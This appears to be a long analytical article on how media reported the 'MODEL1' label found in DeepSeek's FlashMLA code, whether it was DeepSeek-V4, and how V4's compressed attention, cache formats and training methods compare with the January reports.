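Reuters reported the story the same day. *DeepSeek to launch new AI model focused on coding in February* (Sharma, 2026), the first version, was a single sentence followed by a warning that Reuters couldn't verify the report. CGTN (2026), the English-language channel of China's state broadcaster, carried a longer version on 10 January. It narrowed the launch date to mid-February and added that V4 was much better at handling very long coding prompts.

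The Korean site DigitalToday gave a fuller account of the original article. It reported that DeepSeek planned to release V4 around the Lunar New Year, which fell on 17 February, but that the schedule could change, a caveat missing from both Reuters versions.

By 21 January the caveat had largely disappeared. TechNode, an English-language site that covers technology in China, wrote that DeepSeek "plans to release" V4 around the holiday. GMT8 Press, citing earlier reports, wrote that DeepSeek "will release" its next flagship then. Neither named The Information, so readers couldn't tell that the date came from two anonymous people.

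The *South China Morning Post* ran an article about DeepSeek's next model on 19 January, and Asia Business Daily's *Spotlight on DeepSeek's Next Model... Signals of 'Multimodal' Evolution* summarized it for Korean readers. Jordan Nanos, a researcher at the semiconductor consultancy SemiAnalysis, gave another argument for the same date. He thought DeepSeek would very likely release a model with better reasoning around the Lunar New Year, "just as it did last year". R1 had come out nine days before the 2025 holiday. But one earlier release is weak evidence of a pattern, and Nanos may have known about The Information's report.

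The same article included different expectations for the next model. Kevin Xi of the investment firm Interconnected Capital expected progress with images, audio and video, while The Information's sources had talked about coding. The attention kernels in DeepSeek's code could not show whether either expectation was right.

### Why a label in a code library became news

People noticed the code around the first anniversary of R1, when many were already writing about DeepSeek. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026) appeared on 20 January as the first part of a series on Chinese open models. The anniversary also interested investors. Gülen noted that R1 had cut Nvidia's market value by $593 billion in one day, which helps to explain why cryptocurrency sites repeated a story about GPU kernels.

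Journalists had also spent the previous weeks looking for signs of a new model. DeepSeek published two research papers around the start of the year, one on mHC, a change to the links between a model's layers, and one on Engram, a lookup-based memory. The Engram paper, written with researchers from Peking University, came out on 12 January and listed Liang Wenfeng as an author. Two days later, Asia Business Daily covered the papers under the headline *Is DeepSeek's New Model Coming?*, relying on Chinese outlets such as China Business Network, an English name for the financial news company Yicai.

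Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Debuts ‘Sparse Attention’ Next-Generation AI Model* (2025) reported that DeepSeek had spoken of a "next-generation architecture" in September. That remark gave reporters some reason to wonder whether MODEL1, an unknown name beside V32 in the code, was the next step.

### What the reports had in common

Four of the reports compare as follows. The one from AI CERTs is undated, and the others are from 21 January.

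| | GMT8 Press | TechNode | Gülen | AI CERTs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of mentions | 28 | Not given | 28 | 28 to 31 |
| Number of files | 114 | Not given | 114 | 114 |
| MODEL1 separate from V32 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Differences in cache, sparsity and FP8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, among others |
| Verdict on a new architecture | "likely" | Differences "indicating" one | MODEL1 "features" one | "confidence grows" |
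| Source for the code | None | Unnamed developers | Developers and LocalLLaMA | Unnamed "community scanners" |
| Anniversary of R1 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mid-February release | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, citing The Information |

Not all the reports say that the MODEL1 label appears 28 times, the detail that most makes the story sound like the result of an investigation. TechNode's report loses nothing by omitting it, because the number of times a label appears depends on how programmers organize their files and doesn't measure how much a model has changed.

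Every report includes the three technical differences, and GMT8 Press, TechNode and Gülen all list cache layout first, then sparsity, then FP8 decoding. Three people reading the code separately would be unlikely to choose the same three items in the same order. They could just as easily have started with the length of the keys, which the code uses to tell the two models apart. Data Party THU and PaperAgent, whose articles came from an examination of the code, both emphasized the 512-number vectors. GMT8 Press and TechNode didn't mention them, and Gülen did so only when relaying the Reddit discussion.

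So the news reports probably drew on one earlier summary, directly or through each other. The wording of the shorter items also supports this. GMT8 Press began its item with "On the occasion of the first anniversary of DeepSeek-R1", and Lookonchain (2026) opened the headline of its post on the cryptocurrency site CoinMarketCap with the same phrase, *On the occasion of the first anniversary of DeepSeek-R1, a new model*. The stiff English in both suggests a translation, most likely of a Chinese news item, but neither cites an original.

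If the four matching reports all go back to one summary, they contain one person's reading of the code, plus whatever each writer added, rather than four separate confirmations.

That reading was fairly accurate. The code treats MODEL1 separately from V32, and their cache layouts and FP8 formats differ. "Sparsity handling" is vaguer, since both models use sparse attention. It could refer to the extra cache or to the shorter lists of selected entries in DeepSeek's speed tests, and none of the news reports explained which.

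Descriptions of the memory saving were less careful. GMT8 Press mentioned "several differences in memory optimization", which is vague but correct. A user called Lion Of Kurdistan on the social feed of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance described "noticeable memory improvements". AI CERTs claimed the new cache layout "slashes memory usage by half". The actual reduction is 11%, and half is closer to the saving from FP8, which V3.2 already used.

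### Did any of the reporters read the code?

There is no sign that the news reporters examined the code themselves. TechNode and Gülen both credited the discovery to developers, which is a fair way to report a technical finding, but neither linked to a commit or quoted a line of code. GMT8 Press gave no source.

AI CERTs advised that reporters "must secure commit hashes" (the commits' identifiers) and ask whether MODEL1 was a product name. This was good advice, but AI CERTs gave no hashes itself. It also disclosed that some of its content may be AI-generated, so the technical details in the article need confirmation from another source.

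PaperAgent and Data Party THU gave more specific sources than the news outlets did. PaperAgent linked to a specific commit, so readers could check its account and see that it had probably confused deleted lines with added ones. Data Party THU named the file it relied on, although its analysis came from Gemini.

Unlike the news reports, Data Party THU also explained its reasoning. In Gemini's analysis, MODEL1 had to be a new architecture because it ran parallel to V32 in the code and was not a patch to it, and the logical successor to V3.2 was V4. Data Party THU called this likely and ended its article by asking readers whether they agreed. The news reports implied much the same conclusion by putting the GitHub discovery next to the V4 rumor.

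Gülen's article shows how easily the code findings and the earlier rumor could be confused. Its subheading was "The GitHub discovery suggests a mid-February launch for V4", but the code contained no information about V4's launch date or coding ability. The date came from The Information's sources, as did the article's later claim that V4 had done well in internal coding tests. The main text attributes the date to earlier reports, but someone who read only the top of the page would have thought that the code had confirmed the rumor.

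### "Identified", "revealed" and "unveiled"

TechNode opened with the most accurate description of what happened: "Developers have identified references to an unidentified 'MODEL1'". It makes clear that developers found a name in some code. TechNode then wrote that this suggested preparations for a new flagship, an inference readers can doubt even if they accept that the references exist.

Gülen wrote instead that DeepSeek "revealed details of a new model". This is narrowly true, because DeepSeek published code that contained details. But "revealed" normally implies that a company meant to tell people something, and the headline, in which DeepSeek "reveals MODEL1 architecture", reads like the report of an announcement.

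GMT8 Press's headline said MODEL1 was "exposed", which suggests that somebody had uncovered a secret, but its text said the model was "unveiled" for R1's anniversary, which suggests a launch by DeepSeek. Lookonchain also used "unveiled". Lion Of Kurdistan's post said DeepSeek was celebrating R1's first year and had surprised everyone with a model that was a "qualitative leap". The underlying evidence was still the same 28 references in 114 files.

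AI CERTs came closest to arguing that DeepSeek had revealed MODEL1 on purpose. It called the code an "Easter-egg leak", meaning a hidden treat for fans to find, and thought the details, mainly the date, suggested "intentional signalling".

The date is weak evidence, though, because DeepSeek may have uploaded the code days before anyone noticed it. Even if it uploaded the code on 20 January, a company preparing for a February release would have had reason to publish kernels around then anyway.

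DeepSeek's handling of the name also makes a planned reveal less likely. The README's news list didn't mention MODEL1, and the company seems to have deleted the name from the Python comments, where most users would have seen it. The simplest explanation is that its engineers needed a label, deliberately chose an uninformative one, and published the code when it was ready. But DeepSeek must have known that outsiders read its repositories, so it can't have been very worried about them seeing the name.

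### What DeepSeek said

DeepSeek is not known to have commented publicly on MODEL1 between the update and the release of V4 on 24 April. Of the reports from 21 January, only Gülen's noted that the company had not commented. He added that it had not confirmed a date for V4, but he didn't mention having asked the company. TechNode and GMT8 Press didn't mention a comment or a request for one.

The only clearly documented request for comment came before MODEL1 was discovered. Reuters asked DeepSeek about The Information's report on V4, and the company "did not immediately respond", according to the version of the Reuters story that CGTN carried on 10 January.

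AI CERTs claimed that DeepSeek "declined to confirm dates when contacted". This is a stronger claim than Gülen's, since declining to answer is itself a response. But AI CERTs didn't say who had contacted the company or when, and elsewhere in the same article it described DeepSeek as silent. The claim may have been a garbled version of the Reuters request. Even if accurate, it concerned release dates, not the meaning of the label.

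DeepSeek rarely discusses unreleased products, and Bloomberg had called it "secretive" months earlier, so its silence doesn't indicate whether MODEL1 was its next flagship, a smaller model or an abandoned experiment. The company published research papers and code that month but did not explain how they related to its next product. In September, people could see what the sparse attention kernels were for because DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp with them, but in January they had only the code.

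With no official word, people kept looking for clues after the Lunar New Year passed without V4. On 24 February, Wallstreetcn's *DeepSeek updates GitHub, Wall Street recalls the fear of being dominated* (2026) linked another round of GitHub updates to hopes for V4. Those updates mainly concerned applications and tools that connect to DeepSeek's online service, so they had much less to do with model design than the FlashMLA code did.

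In March, the speculation shifted to Hunter Alpha, a free model that had appeared on OpenRouter on 11 March with no developer named. OpenRouter gives developers access to many companies' models. Reuters' *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing* described the theory that Hunter Alpha was DeepSeek's next system. When Reuters tested the chatbot, it called itself "a Chinese AI model primarily trained in Chinese", which did not identify its developer.

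On 3 April, The Information again expected V4 "in the next few weeks", almost the same words it had used twelve weeks earlier. This time it was right, and DeepSeek released a preview on 24 April. Muller (2026), in *China's DeepSeek launches preview of new AI model*, reported that the company promoted it on social media, promising "an ultra-long context of one million words".

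## How much could be inferred from the code in January?

The January reports ran together four claims about MODEL1:

1. FlashMLA supports a second cache format.
2. A model that uses this format exists.
3. The model has a new architecture.
4. The model is V4, and DeepSeek will release it soon.

Each claim assumes the ones above it, so the full story needs much more evidence than the first claim. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader in January was certain about the format and 95% confident that a model existed. If there was a model, the reader saw a 90% chance that its architecture was new. If the architecture was new, they saw a 60% chance that the model was V4, and if it was V4, a 50% chance of a February release. The probability that all the claims were true would then be about 26%, so the reader could find each one plausible and still have good reason to doubt the full story.

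### From a cache format to a model

The code confirms the first claim. The decoding function accepts MODEL1's 584-byte entries and passes them to working kernels, and DeepSeek's tests check the results.

The code is also strong, though indirect, evidence for a model, because DeepSeek probably wouldn't have put this much work into a format with no model in mind. An engineer who only wanted a more flexible library might have let the caller choose the vector sizes and left the tuning for later. The MODEL1 path instead has fixed and rather odd sizes, such as 448 unrotated numbers with seven scale factors. It runs on two generations of GPU, and on Blackwell it has a dedicated 128-head kernel that V3.2 lacks.

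The quality of the kernels didn't show that a model was ready for customers. Kernels depend on a model's dimensions, which engineers can set before training begins, so DeepSeek might have had a finished model, a half-trained one or a small trial version. Fast decoding is also useful during training, because in reinforcement learning a model uses decoding kernels to write large numbers of answers and then learns from their scores.

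### How new was the architecture?

V3.2 could not have run unmodified on the MODEL1 path. Its layers produce 576 numbers per token for the cache, and its later matrices were trained on values without the rotated part. Cutting the entry to 512 numbers would discard 64 that the model had learned to use, and would mix position into an output that the rest of the network was not trained to handle. DeepSeek would have needed to retrain the model, at least in part. MODEL1 therefore had different weights and a different attention design, and in this narrow sense its architecture was new.

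The reports suggested a bigger change than that, but V3.2 is a reason for caution. Like MODEL1, V3.2 had a new form of attention with its own kernels, yet DeepSeek had made it by training V3.1-Terminus further and raised the version number by only 0.1. On the evidence available in January, MODEL1 could have been another step of that size, with the expert layers carried over from V3.2.

The code didn't make clear whether MODEL1 used MLA. The sparse decoding function requires all query heads to share one set of keys and values. MLA meets this requirement if the program applies the expansion matrices to the queries and the attention output instead of to the cached keys and values. Multi-query attention, an older design in which the heads share keys and values from the start, also meets it. The two designs differ in what the model computes before and after it calls the kernel, and FlashMLA doesn't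 include the code for those steps.

### Why people thought it was V4

The label MODEL1 has no version number, so the link to V4 came mostly from The Information's report that V4 was weeks away. The inference was reasonable. A company about to release a major model needs kernels for it, and DeepSeek had just published kernels for a model nobody could identify, so they were probably for V4.

This argument is only as reliable as the report about V4, and it doesn't independently support the February date. There was also no earlier case from which to estimate how long a model would take to appear after its kernels, since DeepSeek had released V3.2-Exp and its kernels together.

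Several other explanations were open in January:

| What MODEL1 might have been | In favor | Against |
|---|---|---|
| V3.2 with a smaller cache | Most kernels share their source code with V32 | V3.2's weights don't fit 512-number keys |
| A retrained V3.2 with a small version number | DeepSeek had made V3.2 in this way | A label such as "V33" would have been the natural choice |
| A smaller model | Speed tests with 64 heads and 512 selected entries | A dedicated kernel for 128 heads, as many as V3.2 has |
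| An experimental model | V3.2-Exp was experimental and had fast kernels too | Tuning for two GPU generations is costly for a trial |
| A placeholder with no model | The uninformative name | Working kernels with their own tests |
| A model that DeepSeek would never release | Companies drop models that disappoint | Public kernels are of little use to outsiders without the weights |

The first explanation and the placeholder explanation were the weakest, because the code contained evidence against both. A smaller model was a serious possibility, but it didn't rule out a flagship, because one label could have covered two models of different sizes.

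The name MODEL1 was weak evidence of which model the code referred to. DeepSeek could write V32 openly because V3.2 was already public. The neutral label beside it suggests that the other model was unannounced, and that the engineers either wanted to keep its name quiet or didn't have one yet. V4 fits that description, but so does any other unreleased model, including one that DeepSeek later abandoned.

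### What attention code leaves out

Most of the parameters in a model like V3.2 are in its expert layers, which FlashMLA doesn't compute. Halving the number of experts would make a model much smaller without changing its attention code. So nobody could estimate MODEL1's parameter count from the update.

The code gives even less information about the model's training data and ability. A kernel does the same arithmetic at the same speed whether the model writes excellent software or has barely started training. FlashMLA would have been the same whether or not the reports that V4 was good at coding were right.

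### The analysis made with Gemini

The Gemini analysis that Data Party THU published identified MODEL1 as the internal name for V4, mainly because the code handled it in parallel with V32. But a program that handles two vector sizes will branch whether the second size belongs to a flagship or to a small trial model. The branch shows that MODEL1's attention differs from V32's. Identifying MODEL1 as V4 also requires assuming that DeepSeek's next model would take the next whole number, which neither V3.1 nor V3.2 had done.

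The analysis wrongly splits V3.2's keys into 128 rotated and 448 unrotated numbers, an error that is easy to miss because the total is right. The figures probably come from MODEL1's cache format, in which the unrotated part takes 448 bytes and the rotated part 128. Gemini seems to have used these byte counts as vector lengths for V3.2.

The update shrank the unrotated part from 512 numbers to 448 and left the rotated part at 64. Gemini's error makes it look as though the rotated part shrank from 128 to 64 and the unrotated part stayed at 448.

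V3.2 already had some of the features that the article listed as new, namely sparse MLA, a cache in FP8 and matrix multiplication in BF16. The article's evidence was that the repository had separate test files for sparse and dense decoding. Those files show that the library supported both, but not when it began to.

Data Party THU presented "Value Vector Position Awareness", an invented name for the overlap between MODEL1's keys and values, as a remedy for positional information that decays in long texts. It is hard to see what decay this could be. Rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so the positional part of a key is as strong at position 100,000 as it would be at position 1.

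The code fits better with a more ordinary explanation, that one vector serves as both key and value to save space in the cache. Positional information then ends up in the value as a side effect.

Gülen reported the same phrase but credited it to the LocalLLaMA forum. He and Data Party THU also described a return to a "standard" 512 dimension, support for Blackwell and a possible role for Engram. Two people could notice the same code changes independently but would be unlikely to invent the same capitalized name, so one account probably drew on the other, or both on a third. Their agreement therefore adds little evidence, and it's unclear whether Gemini or a forum member coined the phrase.

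### Did the code contain Engram or mHC?

There is no good evidence that the MODEL1 code implemented Engram. Gülen mentioned only "potential implementations" of it. Data Party THU attributed the idea to community discussions and guessed that Engram was a method of distributed storage or cache compression, although DeepSeek's paper had already described it as a lookup memory.

AI CERTs went much further, claiming that comments in the kernels referred to both Engram and mHC, and that header files (shared C++ files of definitions) contained mHC "toggles" unique to MODEL1. The decoding function lists every feature a kernel can support, and none is a switch for mHC or Engram.

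AI CERTs also named two files, `sm100_read_write_fp8.cu` and `b200_sparse_gemm.cu`. The sparse decoding code uses neither and follows a different naming scheme, with the GPU generation in the folder name, as in `sm100/decode/head64`. The two files could belong to another part of the library, but the article may be partly AI-generated, and it is at least as likely that the file names were invented.

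The claim is also doubtful because of how the two techniques work. mHC changes the connections between layers, while an attention kernel works inside one layer and never handles the data passed between layers. DeepSeek ran the revised mHC in V4.1-Flash through a separate kernel, which MindStudio calls "Mega-mHC".

Engram uses the tokens in the text to look up entries in a table, but FlashMLA doesn't receive the tokens. By the time the kernel runs, the model has turned them into vectors, and the list of cache entries to read contains only positions in memory. According to MindStudio, Engram holds 196 billion parameters in V4.1-Flash, but even a component that large wouldn't appear in attention code of this kind.

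The extra cache may have made people think of Engram, since it is a second store of information with its own list of entries. But the kernel processes those entries like ordinary cached tokens, which looks more like extra attention than a table of facts. The code didn't rule out Engram or mHC elsewhere in MODEL1. DeepSeek's papers gave people a reason to expect them in January, but the kernels added no further evidence.

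### The V5 names of October 2026

Nine months later, people found references to another unreleased model in DeepSeek's code, this time with a version number. The names `deepseek-v5`, `deepseek-v5-open` and `deepseek-v5-next` were in the public repository of DeepSeek Harness, a program for using the company's models. 快科技's *下一波果然是大的，DeepSeek V5大模型已现身官方代码库* (2026) presented them on 28 October as signs of a new generation.

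The names had been public for over a month by then. 字母榜's *DSH测试文件“泄密”，DeepSeek V5就要来了？* (2026) traced them to 24 September and to Jiang Yichen, one of Harness's main programmers. It also explained what they were for. When a user logs in, Harness asks DeepSeek's server for a list of models and checks whether the user's copy of the program is recent enough for each. The three names are examples in a test of this check:

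| Name | Minimum version of Harness | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| `deepseek-v5` | None given | Harness doesn't recognize the model and hides it |
| `deepseek-v5-open` | 0.0.1 | Every user can see and use the model |
| `deepseek-v5-next` | 99.0.0-alpha.1 | The user has to upgrade first |

The public version of Harness was still in the 0.2 series. The programmer evidently chose 99.0.0 because no real version would reach it, so the test would always trigger the request to upgrade.

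TechNode's *DeepSeek V5 identifiers surface in official Harness code repository* (2026) pointed out that the entries contained no specifications, benchmark results or release schedule. 快科技 went further and called V5 a placeholder, apparently after asking DeepSeek's own chatbot to explain the code. The chatbot's answer was a language model's interpretation of code, like Gemini's in January, and not a statement from the company, although this time the interpretation fits the details well.

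字母榜 argued that even if "v5" was a placeholder, V5 had to be in training or at least on the schedule, because nobody would design a staged release for a model that wasn't on the roadmap and the programmer could have picked any name. But the check works for every future model, so DeepSeek would have wanted to test it whatever it planned to release next. The test needed names that Harness didn't already know, and with V4 on the market, "v5" was the obvious one to type. DeepSeek very likely does plan a V5 at some point, but that was already a safe guess without the test file.

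V5 had not come out by 8 December 2026, though 快科技 had thought a mid-November launch possible. ITBear reported that day in *DeepSeek新模型发布猜测升温 价格参数成焦点* (2026) that there was still no official confirmation of a new model. A short post from DeepSeek's partner CommandCode, "V5 or V4.2", had set off new rumors on 7 December. Cui Tianyi, who leads the Harness team, dismissed them in a group chat as fake news, according to ITBear's *DeepSeek否认V4.2与V5传闻 负责人称消息不实* (2026).

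The evidence for a new attention design did not depend on the name MODEL1. If DeepSeek had used an arbitrary word instead, the kernels would still require 512-number keys, 584-byte entries and seven scale factors. In the Harness test, by contrast, only the name "v5" suggested a new model, and Harness would behave the same way if the programmer had used an arbitrary word throughout the test.

The V5 names referred to the product more explicitly, but they came with no information about it. A version number is also a poor guide to a model's design. 快科技 noted that DeepSeek kept the 4 in V4.1 Flash's name even though the model had a completely new architecture.

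On 2 December, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, its code for running models on Huawei's Ascend chips, and, unlike in the other two cases, named the model the code was for. 崔 (2026), in *DeepSeek再开源，这次又突破了什么？*, reported the company's statement that the code had already handled large amounts of user traffic for V4.1 Flash. Readers could therefore connect details in the code to that model.

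## Did MODEL1 turn out to be DeepSeek-V4?

MODEL1 was very probably DeepSeek-V4. V4's attention matches the MODEL1 path in almost every detail that the January code specified, and vLLM runs V4 through the same FlashMLA function with the same cache format. But DeepSeek is not known to have explained the name, so the identification depends on how closely the two match.

V4 arrived later than the January reports had suggested. DeepSeek tested a context of one million tokens in February, eight times V3.2's limit, but had not released a new flagship model by the Lunar New Year on 17 February. It released the V4 preview on 24 April.

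*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, describes the two models in the release. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. V3.2 falls between them in total size, with 671 billion. Both V4 models accept a context of a million tokens.

### How closely V4 matches the January code

| | MODEL1 path | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
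|---|---|---|---|
| Length of keys and values | 512 | 512 | 512 |
| One vector as both key and value | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Numbers that RoPE rotates | 64 | Last 64 | Last 64 |
| Number formats | BF16 for the rotated part, FP8 for the rest | Same | Same |
| Query heads | 64 or 128 | 64 | 128 |
| Selected entries | 512 with 64 heads, 1,024 with 128 (speed tests) | 512 | 1,024 |
| Attention sink | Optional | Yes | Yes |
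| Second set of entries | Optional extra cache | Sliding window plus compressed entries | Sliding window plus compressed entries |

Some of these rows are weak evidence by themselves. V3.2 also has 128 heads and 64 rotated numbers, and DeepSeek credits the attention sink to earlier work, including OpenAI's.

The number of selected entries is much better evidence. DeepSeek's speed tests for 512-number keys paired 64 heads with 512 entries and 128 heads with 1,024, and V4 uses the same pairs. In January, the 64-head tests could have been for a smaller model or for half of a larger one. It now looks as though the MODEL1 label covered two models of different sizes.

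The match also shows that MODEL1 did not use MLA. V4 uses multi-query attention, which explains why the vectors shrank from 576 numbers to 512. V4 has no expansion matrix between the stored vector and the key, so it can rotate 64 of the 512 numbers in place and doesn't need V3.2's 64 extra ones.

### CSA, HCA and the purpose of the extra cache

The January code allowed for a second cache but contained no explanation of what a model would keep in it. In V4, one cache holds the most recent 128 tokens in full and the other holds compressed entries, each covering several tokens. V4 uses two kinds of compression.

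Compressed Sparse Attention (CSA) merges every four tokens into one entry. For each of the 512 numbers in the entry, the model scores the four tokens, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and takes a weighted sum. Suppose the tokens are "The cat drank the", their values for the first number are 2, 6, 4 and 2, and their scores are 0, 2, 1 and 0. The weights are about 8%, 61%, 22% and 8%, so the merged number is about 4.9. The scores can differ for the second number, so one part of the entry can mostly describe "cat" and another part "drank".

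Each CSA entry except the first also draws on the four tokens before its own group, so it mixes eight tokens, but the model still stores only one entry for every four. An indexer like V3.2's then picks the most relevant entries. Flash selects 512 entries, which correspond to 2,048 tokens of text, the same number V3.2 selects. Pro selects 1,024, which correspond to 4,096. The shorter lists in the January speed tests therefore didn't mean the model would use less of the text.

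Heavily Compressed Attention (HCA) merges every 128 tokens into one entry, without overlap. A text of a million tokens becomes 8,192 entries, and the model attends to all of them. After the first two layers, V4 alternates between CSA and HCA.

With compression alone, a token couldn't read the recent tokens in its own group, because the group's compressed entry could include information from later tokens, which it must not use. In an HCA layer, the first 127 tokens of a text would have no compressed entry to read. So V4 adds a sliding window, which keeps the last 128 tokens uncompressed in every layer.

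vLLM passes the window to FlashMLA as the main cache and the compressed entries as the extra one. This may look backwards, since the compressed entries cover nearly the whole text. But every layer has a window, while the first two layers of Flash have no compressed entries, so the compressed cache is the one that has to be optional.

The other options in the January code also fit this design:

- **Different block sizes.** vLLM reserves memory for 256 tokens of text at a time. That is 64 entries in a CSA layer but only two in an HCA layer.
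- **Variable lengths.** After 300 tokens, a CSA layer has 75 compressed entries and an HCA layer has two. The program passes these lengths to the kernel, which then skips the unused places in the list.
- **One softmax for both caches.** V4 weighs the tokens in the window against the compressed entries in a single calculation, with the attention sink in the same denominator.

The kernel can also run HCA, which isn't sparse, because vLLM treats HCA as sparse attention with a list long enough to include every compressed entry, up to 8,192.

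### Why V4 rotates the output back

V4 uses the same vectors as keys and values, so the value at position s also includes that position's rotation, R(s). The query's rotation cancels the absolute positions in the attention scores, but not in the values.

If you put 1,000 irrelevant tokens in front of a text and the model gives them no weight, the distances between the original tokens don't change, so the weights aₛ don't either. But every R(s) becomes R(s + 1000), so the next layer receives different numbers for the same words in the same order.

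V4 corrects this by rotating the last 64 numbers of each head's output back by the angle for the current position t. With the 1,000 extra tokens, the combined rotation is R(−t − 1000)R(s + 1000), which still equals R(s − t).

DeepSeek calls the inverse rotation a "countermeasure". This is evidence against the idea, which Data Party THU published in January, that "Value Vector Position Awareness" was a feature meant to preserve positional information. Absolute position in the values was a side effect that DeepSeek had to remove. The idea wasn't completely wrong, however, because after the correction, what an entry adds to the output still depends on its distance from the current token, which wasn't true of V3.2's values.

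A compressed entry covers several positions but gets only one rotation. vLLM merges the tokens, then rotates the result according to a single position assigned to the group.

vLLM applies the inverse rotation after the kernel has finished, just before the layer combines the outputs of its heads.

### Does V4 run on the MODEL1 path?

The code that runs V4 provides more direct evidence than the list of features. vLLM calls FlashMLA's decoding function with an attention sink, an extra cache and a separate length for each cache. It sets the size of a cache entry at 584 bytes, as the January code required for MODEL1. Each query has 512 numbers, and the function in the March copy of FlashMLA uses that length to set ModelType, so this call would set it to MODEL1.

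Some smaller details also match. DeepSeek's MODEL1 tests rounded each block of the cache up to a multiple of 576 bytes. vLLM does the same for V4, with a code comment that FlashMLA needs it. The January tests gave no reason for the padding. DeepSeek's V4 report gives a likely one, that aligning blocks with the units in which the hardware fetches memory can make the kernel faster.

SGLang uses FlashMLA in the same way. LMSYS, the organization behind SGLang, writes in its announcement, *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0*, that one kernel call handles both the sliding window and the compressed entries, with the compressed entries as the extra cache. The blogger tom-jerr found the same split into 448 unrotated and 64 rotated numbers in SGLang's source code.

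This evidence has one gap. vLLM's call includes an output argument that the function didn't have in the March copy, so vLLM uses a later or modified version of FlashMLA, in which somebody could have renamed the label. vLLM's own attention code uses the name `deepseek_v4` for the model.

Moore Threads, a Chinese GPU maker, has a version of the library for its own chips, and a copy from August 2026 also still uses the old name, MODEL1. Error messages in the company's *Source code for mate.flashmla* describe the extra cache and the attention sink as "only supported for sparse MODEL1 decode". An experimental function for MODEL1 also takes a compression ratio, the length of the compressed cache and a window as inputs.

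Those inputs matter because the January decoding function had no setting for compression. Moore Threads' engineers evidently understood MODEL1 to compress its cache along the length of the text, as V4 does. They may have learned this from DeepSeek or drawn the same conclusion as everyone else once V4 was out.

### A close match or proof?

V4 is a close match for MODEL1, but not a confirmed one. FlashMLA would treat any model with the right vector sizes and cache format as MODEL1, so V4 running on that path shows only that the two are compatible. A statement from DeepSeek or a commit replacing "MODEL1" with "V4" would settle the question, but neither has appeared.

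MODEL1 could have been the name of an internal prototype that had V4's attention but differed from the released models in other ways. The kernels contain only the attention code, so they aren't enough to tell whether the name referred to a prototype or the finished model.

MODEL1 is much less likely to have been an unrelated model. DeepSeek would have had to design another model with the same vectors, the same cache format and the same two pairs of head counts and selected entries. It would then have had to write and publish fast kernels for that model without ever releasing the model.

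### How much memory V4 saves

The step from 656 to 584 bytes makes each cache entry 11% smaller. V4's total saving is far larger because it stores fewer entries.

vLLM estimates that a text of a million tokens needs 9.62 GiB of cache in V4, compared with 83.9 GiB in a model built like V3.2. Both figures assume 61 layers and BF16, at two bytes per number. They also include the keys that the indexer stores, which have 128 numbers each. The calculation, with a million tokens taken as 1,048,576, works out as follows:

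- **V3.2-style model:** 1,048,576 entries × (576 + 128) × 2 bytes = 1.375 GiB per layer, or 83.9 GiB in 61 layers
- **CSA layer in V4:** 262,144 entries × (512 + 128) × 2 bytes = 320 MiB
- **HCA layer in V4:** 8,192 entries × 512 × 2 bytes = 8 MiB
- **V4 in total:** 30 CSA layers × 320 MiB + 31 HCA layers × 8 MiB = 9.62 GiB

The sliding window adds only an eighth of a MiB per layer.

V4's shorter vectors alone would reduce the total from 83.9 to 76.3 GiB, and compression reduces it further to 9.62 GiB. The saving from shorter vectors, which people could calculate in January, was about a tenth of the whole reduction.

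They had no way to calculate the other nine tenths, because the code didn't show how many tokens each entry would cover.

In practice, V4 stores most of its attention cache in FP8 and the indexer's keys in FP4, which uses half a byte per number. According to vLLM, this roughly halves the 9.62 GiB again. DeepSeek similarly reports that, at a million tokens, Pro's cache is 10% the size of V3.2's and Flash's is 7%.

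Pro needs 27% of V3.2's computation per token, and Flash needs 10%. Pro saves less partly because it uses more parameters.

Compression also reduces how much data the GPU reads for each new token. In a CSA layer, Pro reads 1,024 compressed entries and 128 from the window, about 657 KiB in the 584-byte format, or half of V3.2's 1,312 KiB. An HCA layer reads much more at a million tokens, about 4.6 MiB, but it doesn't need an indexer. V3.2's indexer would have to score a million keys before the main attention could start.

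In LMSYS's tests using SGLang on Nvidia's B200 chips, V4 generated 199 tokens per second with a context of 4,000 tokens and 180 with a context of 900,000.

### What else was missing from the January code

V4 differs from V3.2 in several ways that attention kernels couldn't have revealed. One is mHC, which changes the links between layers. In an ordinary model of this type, each layer adds its output to a vector that runs through the whole network. V4 has four such vectors side by side and mixes them at every step:

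X′ = BX + C·F(AX)

Here X contains the four vectors, A combines them into one input for the layer, and F is the layer. C distributes the layer's output among the four vectors, and B mixes their previous values.

B could make the numbers slightly larger each time. A 10% increase, repeated over 61 layers, would multiply them by more than 300. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable with the unconstrained version of this method. In mHC, B can't contain negative numbers, and each of its rows and columns must add up to one.

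In a simplified case with two vectors, B could have the rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75). If the first number is 10 in the first vector and 2 in the second, mixing changes them to 8 and 4, and the total is still 12.

The combined input AX is the same size as a layer's input in an ordinary model, so an attention kernel would look the same with or without mHC.

V4 also uses a different optimizer, Muon, for most of its weights. An optimizer is the procedure that determines how the weights change during training. Muon evens out the singular values of the change to each matrix, which measure how strongly the change acts in different directions. This helps keep a few directions from dominating each step.

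Muon, the optimizer used to train V4, evens out the singular values in ten rounds of arithmetic. In the last two, each singular value σ becomes 2σ − 1.5σ³ + 0.5σ⁵, so 0.9 turns into 1.002 and then 1.000. DeepSeek chose Muon because training converged faster and was more stable. Muon is used only during training, so code for running a model doesn't include it.

V4's training rules out one explanation that was open in January, that MODEL1 was a retrained V3.2 with a small version number. DeepSeek trained Flash on 32 trillion tokens and Pro on 33 trillion, starting with texts of 4,000 tokens and lengthening them in stages to a million. It used full attention at first and introduced sparse attention when the texts reached 64,000 tokens. DeepSeek had added sparse attention to V3.2 by further training a finished model.

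### How the January predictions turned out

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| MODEL1 has a new attention design | Right |
| MODEL1 is V4 | Very probably right |
| V4 comes out in mid-February | Wrong, by more than two months |
| V4 beats Claude and GPT models at coding | Uncertain, and dependent on which models |
| V4 uses mHC | Right |
| V4 uses Engram | Wrong |

The code directly supported only the prediction about the attention design, and that prediction understated the change. The reports had focused on cache layout, sparsity and FP8, but the largest change was compression along the sequence of tokens.

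The mistaken February date had come from The Information's sources, not from the code.

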